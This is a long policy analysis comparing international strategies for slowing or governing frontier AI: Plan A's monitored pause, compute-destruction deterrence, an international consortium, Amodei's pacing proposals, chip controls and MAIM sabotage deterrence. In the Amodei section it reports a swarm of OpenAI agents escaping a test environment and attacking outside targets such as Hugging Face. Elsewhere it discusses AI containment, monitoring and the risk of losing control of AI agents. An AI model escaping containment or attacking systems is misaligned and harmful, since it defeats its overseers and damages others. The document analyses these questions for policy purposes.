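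In the mid-2030s, the governments would pause development once AI outperformed top human experts and was also faster and cheaper. Security would be strict enough to contain these systems, so developers would not need to be sure they were aligned. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, guards would search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor for suspicious behaviour. During the pause, the contained systems would work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers would probably need more than a decade to solve it, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster might do it in a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue.

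Around 2040 in the story, governments would give the AI systems final authority over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, once researchers were confident that the systems were aligned. People would still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence would follow soon afterwards, though Alexander thinks there would be no need to hurry at that point.

Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. In the plan's forecast, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. A "citizen's dividend" would support everyone else. The plan also calls for countries to limit growth to one doubling a year, because small differences in growth would soon upset the balance of power. If two equal economies grew by 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times the size of the second after ten years. The treaty would therefore have to cover robots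 and factories as well as AI models.

Another commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubted that the pause could work, arguing that people would lose control of millions of brilliant AI agents however closely they watched them. An author replied by explaining why it would be hard to use those agents to build superintelligence in secret. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since the agents might gain power without being improved further. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but thinks every alternative is worse.

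### Mutually assured compute destruction

Any government that left the deal in the 2030s would have far more computing power than it had at the start. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the new data centres should therefore be destroyed if the deal fails, to return the world to roughly where it was before the deal. The mechanism is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's AI computing power if the other breaks the deal.

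Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, explains how the plan would work. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. A government that caught the other cheating could stop sending the messages and destroy the sites. Chip factories and robots would be in equally exposed special zones. Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in line with what it owned before the deal.

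### What happens if the deal fails

The critique compares this extra computing power to dry tinder piled up next to a fire. By the authors' own figures, the total computing power of the world's AI chips would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. They also estimate that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the speed of an intelligence explosion by about five.

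A hundredfold rise is two tenfold increases, which gives 5 × 5, or 25. A ten-thousandfold rise is four, which gives 625. The table applies these figures to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030:

| Year in which the deal fails | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion | Length if a tenth of the year cannot be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
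| 2033 | 100 | 25 | about 15 days | about 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | about 14 hours | about 37 days |

In a discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, one reader objected that extra chips cannot shorten every experiment. The last column allows for this by assuming that steps that chips cannot shorten make up a tenth of the year. That fraction is only illustrative, but it changes the result for 2040 from hours to weeks.

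The estimate of a fivefold gain is uncertain too, and the calculation applies it four times. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, an explosion in 2040 would be 16 times as fast and take about 23 days, so a single day looks like an extreme case. A few weeks would still give governments very little time to respond, but inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation might not be too late.

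Methods would accumulate along with chips. Companies would publish techniques that regulators had banned as too dangerous, so a government that broke the deal could use them all at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. A government that feared a rival was about to start one would have a reason to go first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10%, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent. There are signs that other constraints already slow research at Anthropic, so this possibility is hard to dismiss.

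### Would the threat work?

Davidson raised this problem when commenting on a draft of the paper, and mutually assured compute destruction is the paper's main answer to it. Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation or destroy the chips fast enough, or that they would be willing to destroy them.

A government planning to cheat could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. By the time inspectors noticed, it might have copied its new models and methods to a safe place, which would give it a head start even if it lost its data centres. The critique suggests that developers everywhere train their AI systems to refuse such work, but acknowledges that this would be difficult because engineers have to look for the same weaknesses to fix them.

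Even if cheating is detected, a delay of days could be fatal. The cheating country might use that time to disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Keeping each country's military away from its own data centres would help. But the arrangement becomes harder to maintain when a third power catches up. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither could stop Europe alone, and the United States would have to rely on China to do its part.

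The political problem looks worst. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here stop them from enforcing the deal, because if China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. Both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, these might make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax limits on its chip exports, and far more people would lobby against destroying most of the economy.

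China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the story, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. The chips in storage reflect an older distribution, with 80% in the United States and 8% in China. Destroying all the other chips would leave the United States with ten times as much computing power as China. The threat of destruction would therefore be a stronger deterrent to cheating for China than for the United States. An American president might even be tempted to act on weak evidence, since the destruction would restore the old American lead.

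As a remedy, the critique suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove human hesitation, but also the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm.

### Freezing hardware instead

Governments could avoid the build-up by doing the reverse of Plan A. They would ban new data centres and chip factories but let capability rise slowly through better methods. Without the extra chips, an intelligence explosion would be no faster than before, and governments would have less to destroy if the deal failed.

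This approach also has drawbacks. Developers with a fixed supply of chips would probably turn to neuralese sooner, and better methods would leak to secret projects more easily than chips would. Companies could limit the leaks by strengthening security and by choosing methods that work only at very large scale or on specially designed chips.

Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards freezing hardware first because that would be easier to reverse. Governments could build data centres later if new methods looked too dangerous, whereas switching away from Plan A would mean demolishing valuable data centres and factories, which their owners would resist. This is a good argument while nobody knows whether the destruction threat would work. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant estimated that strict limits on computing power could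 gain 15 to 30 years even if research on methods continued, and another counted the idea among about five serious competitors to Plan A.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes Davidson's criticism as constructive. The disagreement is fairly narrow, since Davidson also supports a slowdown and accepts that extra computing power could make AI easier to align. But building more data centres makes sense only if that benefit is large and both the monitoring and the threat of destruction are reliable.

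### Who decides what is allowed

Some critics think Plan A describes only half of a deal. It explains in detail how governments would see each other's research and punish violations, but includes very little on how they would decide what counts as a violation. If one government dislikes what another's companies are doing, Plan A proposes that "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

Suppose Chinese regulators approve a training method that American experts consider dangerous. American officials could see exactly what the Chinese company was doing, but if talks failed they could only accept it, make threats or destroy data centres. Trade agreements usually have procedures for settling disputes before they escalate. Governments might reasonably refuse to expose their economies to destruction without a similar procedure.

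The draft treaty for a halt has less of this problem because it fixes numerical limits in advance and requires American and Chinese consent to change them. Plan A requires constant new decisions about how far to raise the ceiling, when AI has reached the level of top experts, and when it is safe to go further. A mutual veto could leave the two governments deadlocked on each of these, while a majority vote would let other countries overrule one or both of them.

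*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects the idea of a central planner. Under the plan, American and Chinese regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research, the evidence would be public, and everyone would have ten more years to learn by trial and error. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly without trusting each other.

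Public evidence and narrow bans would mean fewer disputes but wouldn't settle the biggest ones, as the disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold suggests. The wartime comparison is only partly reassuring, because the Allies had a common enemy and could tell when they had defeated it. Governments setting the pace of AI development would have to agree on how dangerous AI was and when the danger had passed.

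### An international consortium

A joint project with formal voting rules would deal with such disputes more directly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a consortium that would do all frontier training for its members. It would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and later superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The consortium would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

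The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries that matter to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each country's voting power would depend on its share of the investment. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give an AI system or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

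The consortium would hire one or more companies to do the work. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and every founder would have access to a switch that could shut the data centres down. The model weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, so no country could simply take them. These safeguards resemble the destruction threat in Plan A, but the partners holding the switches would mostly be allies, and using a switch would not require attacking another country's territory.

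A drawback of the consortium is that one organisation would control the most powerful AI, whereas Plan A would spread it among competing companies. The consortium might also be bureaucratic and slow to correct its mistakes. And it would speed up development at first, because members would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies could otherwise manage. This faster start is meant to give the consortium a large enough lead to pause later.

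That exchange depends heavily on China's agreement. The design leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to buy a share, but China could never outvote the United States on ordinary decisions. Countries that stayed out and agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap access to AI and a share of the profits. If China refused those terms, the consortium would become one side of the race, with more money and larger training runs than before.

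## The case for limits at home first and a treaty only where it can be verified

A government can regulate its own companies without waiting for a rival to sign a treaty. Some people therefore want democracies to slow their frontier developers now, and to seek agreement with China only where each side can verify that the other is complying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and developed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

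As recently as January 2026, Amodei described AI as an existential risk but considered a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. Two developments changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents, without being asked to, broke out of a test environment and attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

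### From company offices to talks with China

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders from an organisation such as METR who would have ongoing access to a company, much like its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, adds that evaluators would have desks and company computers and would publish their findings. The company could redact legally sensitive material, customers' private data and core trade secrets, but could not suppress a conclusion just because it was embarrassing.

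Anthropic committed to this immediately, and evaluators had started work by November. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators might also help set the speed limit. In a CBS television interview, Amodei suggested that they could tell companies what pace evaluators can keep up with, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*.

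Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. For example, a model that could break out of most ordinary test environments would trigger a checkpoint, and its developer could not go further until it had shown that the model would not escape or seize other machines. Companies might also limit training compute, or how quickly they use AI to do AI research. Rivals that agree to hold back can violate competition law, and Amodei accepts that some of this coordination would need government support.

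Finally, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". 新智元 reports that Amodei ranks a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as biological weapons, as the easiest agreement to reach. Shared tests for cyber and biological risks before a model's release are harder, and a global cap on the speed of AI-driven AI research is harder still. In November, Amodei restated the aim as coordinating with China on safety while keeping American export controls on chips.

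The ranking makes sense because the harder agreements also need more verification. Neither government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen, so a promise to keep AI from helping them could hold even with weak checks. But a state that cheated on a cap on research speed could gain a decisive advantage, so its rivals would want to see inside its laboratories. American evaluators at an American company would not assure China that the United States was complying, but they would give both governments some practical experience of what an inspector needs to see.

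### Why Amodei rejects a pause

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that developers can make AI safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the CBS interview he also rejected a bill from two members of Congress that would ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. He said it would sacrifice medical breakthroughs. His father died of hepatitis C a few years before a new drug raised the cure rate from about 40% to 95%.

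His objection may depend more on feasibility than the November wording suggests. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that in December he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last. The reasoning behind Plan A is similar, and also treats the collapse of a deal as the main danger.

Because of the same worry, Amodei argues that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over Chinese projects, a passage that Shultz (2026) criticises in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If American companies slowed further, Amodei expects Chinese developers would pull ahead and take the alignment risks that American companies had avoided. Even if those risks caused no harm, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily,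 for example with AI-driven drones.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of this argument "more asserted than demonstrated". A better model does not produce drones without factories, minerals and engineers. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape control and then treating it as a weapon that would obey China. Amodei considers both outcomes, so the contradiction is weaker than Bauschard suggests.

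A "lead" is harder to define. The United States may be ahead in mathematics while China is ahead in robots, and a Chinese company could overtake an American one with its next release. If a rule ties the permitted slowdown to the size of the lead, somebody has to measure that lead, and companies that want to go faster will have a reason to choose a low figure.

Limits at home also don't prevent accidents in other countries. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes this objection to Amodei's wider approach, arguing that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government had joined the coalition.

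### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who hopes never to use that technology or those rules could consistently have signed.

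The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, identified three claims behind the request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good response. The signatories gave no specific justification for these claims. IFP found empirical support for the claim about automation, but it was much less clear how much progress would speed up. Anthropic's benchmarks showed faster growth in capability, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August. The evidence for the other two claims is mostly qualitative.

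IFP would define pacing as a conditional commitment. Governments would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, it would have incentives to move chips and staff to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Capability might still grow much faster than it does today. IFP's version of pacing is far weaker than the rising ceiling in Plan A, so company leaders' support for "pacing" does not show how much slowing they would accept.

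### Preparing to verify an agreement

IFP made 23 recommendations, several of which would prepare the ground for a treaty without committing anyone to it:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology. The consortium would set up shared hardware for tests and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.
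- Two American research agencies would fund further work on verification, and philanthropists would pay for prizes.
- Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's help.
- American officials would use the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

The aim is to make agreements possible "between mutually distrustful parties", in the words of Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version by the same researchers. They chose measures that would be worth having even if AI research never became fully automatic. Verification research easily qualifies, because it costs little compared with a frontier data centre and governments would need it for either a halt or a slowdown. But an American consortium could spend years on equipment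 that Chinese inspectors then refuse to trust, so talks with China should probably influence the design from the start.

IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead to gain time and bargaining power. Amodei's similar plan has already annoyed Beijing. China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing AI development will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

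### How much time waiting periods would buy

Amodei's November essay proposes a more specific limit, under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

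Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Waiting periods do more:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
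|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay achieves so little because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the postponed run can then use those improvements. A waiting period affects the feedback loop directly, because researchers always have to work with older AI.

That handicap grows as progress speeds up. If AI's usefulness for research doubles every six months, a model that is 75 days old is about three-quarters as useful as the newest one. If usefulness doubles every month, the older model is less than a fifth as useful. This would help explain why the later milestone is delayed more.

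The estimates are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version would apply only to significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The figures for the 14-day wait are based on it remaining in force throughout the acceleration, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

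Lifland would like longer waiting periods and puts more hope in caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach dangerous levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland agrees that governments should have the power to block such models, but expects bitter arguments over each decision because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Under a treaty, rival governments would have those arguments with each other, which is a good reason to prefer a cap on computing power. Inspectors would still have to tell research apart from ordinary use.

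### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. He did not see the point of a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models give researchers plenty of real failures to learn from.

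This is a good argument that time is worth more now than in 2023. It does not show that slowing is better than stopping, because researchers could keep studying current models during a halt. To establish that, Amodei would also need to show that researchers could learn things about alignment from the next models that they cannot learn from current ones, and that this knowledge would be worth the added danger.

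Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead is much shorter. It may be too short even for Amodei's estimate, since Finke's figure of about seven months is less than the one year at the low end of Amodei's range. If American companies can slow only by the amount of their lead, they need a bigger lead or Chinese restraint to gain that year.

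How much a year is worth depends partly on whether AI can speed up safety research too. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Results like that support Amodei's optimism, but they come from a problem where progress can be measured. There is no agreed measure of whether a superintelligent system would remain safe once people could no longer check its work. Lifland expects safety research to take longer, even with AI's help.

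The two men also disagree about what to try first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard for a slowdown such as Plan A. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it, which is close to Amodei's upper limit on slowing down. Lifland's order could use up more of the US lead during negotiations, but it could also produce an agreement that lasts much longer than the lead could.

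### Rules from a company that must follow them

Anthropic would benefit from some of the rules that Amodei proposes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic already runs many of the tests that it wants governments to require of everyone. A common speed limit on AI development would also tend to keep companies in their current ranking. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, points out that Amodei's restrictions would hold back Chinese open-source models, which compete with Anthropic.

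Karpf's most practical objection is that the evaluators may not stay independent of the AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the AI industry pays evaluators properly, they will depend on its money. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

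Amodei responds by asking for legislation as well as voluntary action. His November framework would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei would also leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and would not shield compliant companies from lawsuits. Those provisions could cost Anthropic a good deal, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole plan as self-serving.

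METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its own threshold, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Until a law gives evaluators the right to keep their access and publish their findings, they need permission for both from the company they are checking.

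## The case for relying on a lead and on deterrence

Amodei sees the American lead over China as a way to make a slowdown possible. Others see the lead itself as the main protection, and still others would rely on threats to sabotage any country that tries to build superintelligence first. Both of these latter groups doubt that a treaty could hold when so much might depend on a few months' advantage.

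### Why a lead might be safer than a treaty

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for staying ahead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years. As a precedent for such a lead, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, or perhaps a few months if AI improved fast enough. He thinks this could hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

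He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" for the same reason. A government that took AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it would also realise that falling behind could be permanent, so it would have a strong motive to cheat and would expect its rival to cheat too.

Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads. A secret store of 100 extra warheads changes very little when two countries have 5,000 each, but it is decisive if both have disarmed completely. He thinks an AI agreement would be as fragile as complete disarmament, because a small secret head start could grow into an overwhelming one.

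The comparison is strongest against agreements that leave large data centres standing, as both the draft treaty for a halt and Plan A would. It is weaker against an agreement to destroy most AI chips, since a violator would first have to replace them.

### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. A country that is well ahead could give up some of its lead to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or to move much of its computing power to alignment research. After a six-month pause, a country that started two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead, but one that started only two months ahead would be four months behind, so it probably wouldn't pause at all.

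Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a US promise not to interfere in its affairs. Aschenbrenner says this approach worked for nuclear weapons. But in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, it offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had had the bomb for 19 years and had helped write the text. Another weakness of the deal is that a United States able to disarm China at will could also break its promise, and China would know that before it signed.

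Anthropic is among the most prominent current defenders of relying on a lead. In a May 2026 policy paper, it argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped China from evading chip controls and from distilling American models (training its own models on their answers). The company expects a lead of that size to help it discuss safety with Chinese experts.

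That would be a large improvement on Finke's estimate of about seven months, but a lead could also widen without any new policy. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when AI doubles its pace of progress, while its rival continues at the old pace. A year later, the leader has made two years' progress and the rival one, so the gap has grown to 19 months. The rival could prevent this by automating its own research or by stealing the leader's methods. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that weak security made such theft trivially easy, and that the United States would lose its lead unless AI companies fixed their security.

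Several competing American companies share this lead. If one paused for six months, its American rivals would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. To use the lead to work on safety, the US government would have to slow all of them at once, so the strategy needs much the same domestic limits that Amodei proposes.

### Export controls on chips

Chip controls are the main tool for keeping China behind. Without enough advanced chips, Chinese companies can't train the largest models, run as many experiments or serve as many customers. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It also pressed Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of that equipment, to cooperate.

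Chinese companies can get around the controls by renting chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The rule came the same week as a planned meeting between presidents Trump and Xi. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were preparing for China to respond.

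*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter chip controls, together with efforts to prevent distillation, could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027. But restricted Nvidia chips that draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China despite the controls, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

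Critics object that the controls encourage China to replace American chips with its own. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) think the controls reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop advanced ones. Aschenbrenner didn't expect China's weaker chips to keep it out of the race. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. But chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, and China builds power stations much faster than the United States does.

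China was spending heavily on chip factories anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the controls have added. But they may be reducing the leverage the United States would need to negotiate a treaty. As long as China wants American chips, the United States can offer them in return for inspections. If China made all its own chips, it would have less reason to accept that offer, and foreign inspectors would find its chips harder to count.

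The controls may also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) makes this objection and also warns about Taiwan, where American companies get their most advanced chips. If Beijing believed those chips were about to give the United States a decisive advantage, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

So far the controls haven't prevented dialogue between the two governments. But China gives up little by talking, whereas an agreement that froze the present distribution of chips would require it to accept second place. If the United States wants such an agreement, it will probably have to relax the controls at some point, and so give up part of the lead they protect.

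### Deterrence through sabotage

If a lead in superintelligence would be as decisive as Aschenbrenner believes, other countries have good reason to destroy the leader's data centres while they still can. He acknowledges this in a footnote. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their strategy on this incentive. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

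They reject both a voluntary halt and a race to win. Armed forces want the capabilities that a halt would ban, and without verification or the threat of force each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A crash American programme to build superintelligence would fail because China could see the site from space and would not wait for the programme to succeed.

China would have reason to intervene whether or not the United States kept control of its system. If the United States lost control, the system might destroy China along with everyone else, and if it didn't, China would be at its mercy. Chinese leaders wouldn't need to know which was more likely, because either would threaten their survival. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three writers ask American readers to imagine the reverse, with Beijing about to pull ahead and Washington deciding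 what to do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives as its main example of a project worth stopping an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. It describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, the copies would do a decade's research in a year.

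A government that wanted to stop such a project could escalate in five steps:

1. Spy on the developer's offices, staff phones and internal messages.
2. Sabotage the project secretly, for example by stealing model weights, corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Attack the data centre or its power supply openly with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

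Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps would usually be enough, and that no country could easily protect itself. Burying a data centre would make it take three to five times as long to build and bring its cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. A government that expects sabotage would therefore not make an open bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it already exists without a treaty. Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction would instead have to be set up, with governments deliberately building their data centres within a rival's reach.

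### The parallel with nuclear deterrence

The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the situation in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. To preserve that deterrence, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to reach a similar understanding not to fortify their data centres. They also want data centres to be built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

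But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens action before a project is finished. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In his view, peace in the Cold War came from each side knowing that a first strike would fail, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to launch one.

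Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that it doesn't need some of the features that make nuclear deterrence work. For instance, a country doesn't have to be able to survive an attack and retaliate, and sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who carried it out. This answers the complaint that MAIM is unlike nuclear deterrence, but pre-emption makes the threat look less stable, because leaders who have to act before they are attacked must rely on a forecast of what the other side is about to do.

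### Deciding when to attack

AI research is being automated gradually, with no step as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. The policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that if the United States approaches superintelligence in small steps, no single step looks worth a war.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports a halt, raises another difficulty in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually also better at AI research, and its developers can't fully predict what it will be able to do. A government that wants the economic benefits of the next model therefore can't promise to avoid dangerous capabilities.

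Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors would clearly justify sabotage, and that a red line can work without being exact. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how bad it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the power grid.

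A blackout is obvious once it happens, though, and the victim can still respond. By the time a rival notices that AI research has become fully automatic, it may have very little time left to act. At Anthropic, for example, AI assistance may already be worth about ten times the former research labour, but because people still take part, the company would not have crossed this red line. It might not cross it until shortly before the danger became acute.

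People disagree about how much warning there would be. MIRI notes that some people expect an automated research programme to move too fast for outsiders to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections such a programme would take months or years to reach superintelligence, and that governments could choose earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster.

Deterrence also requires states to see what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Developers might hide a data centre or spread a project over many small sites, and even a data centre in plain view reveals little about what the model inside can do. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any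 race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think security at most AI companies is too lax to keep information from well-resourced governments.

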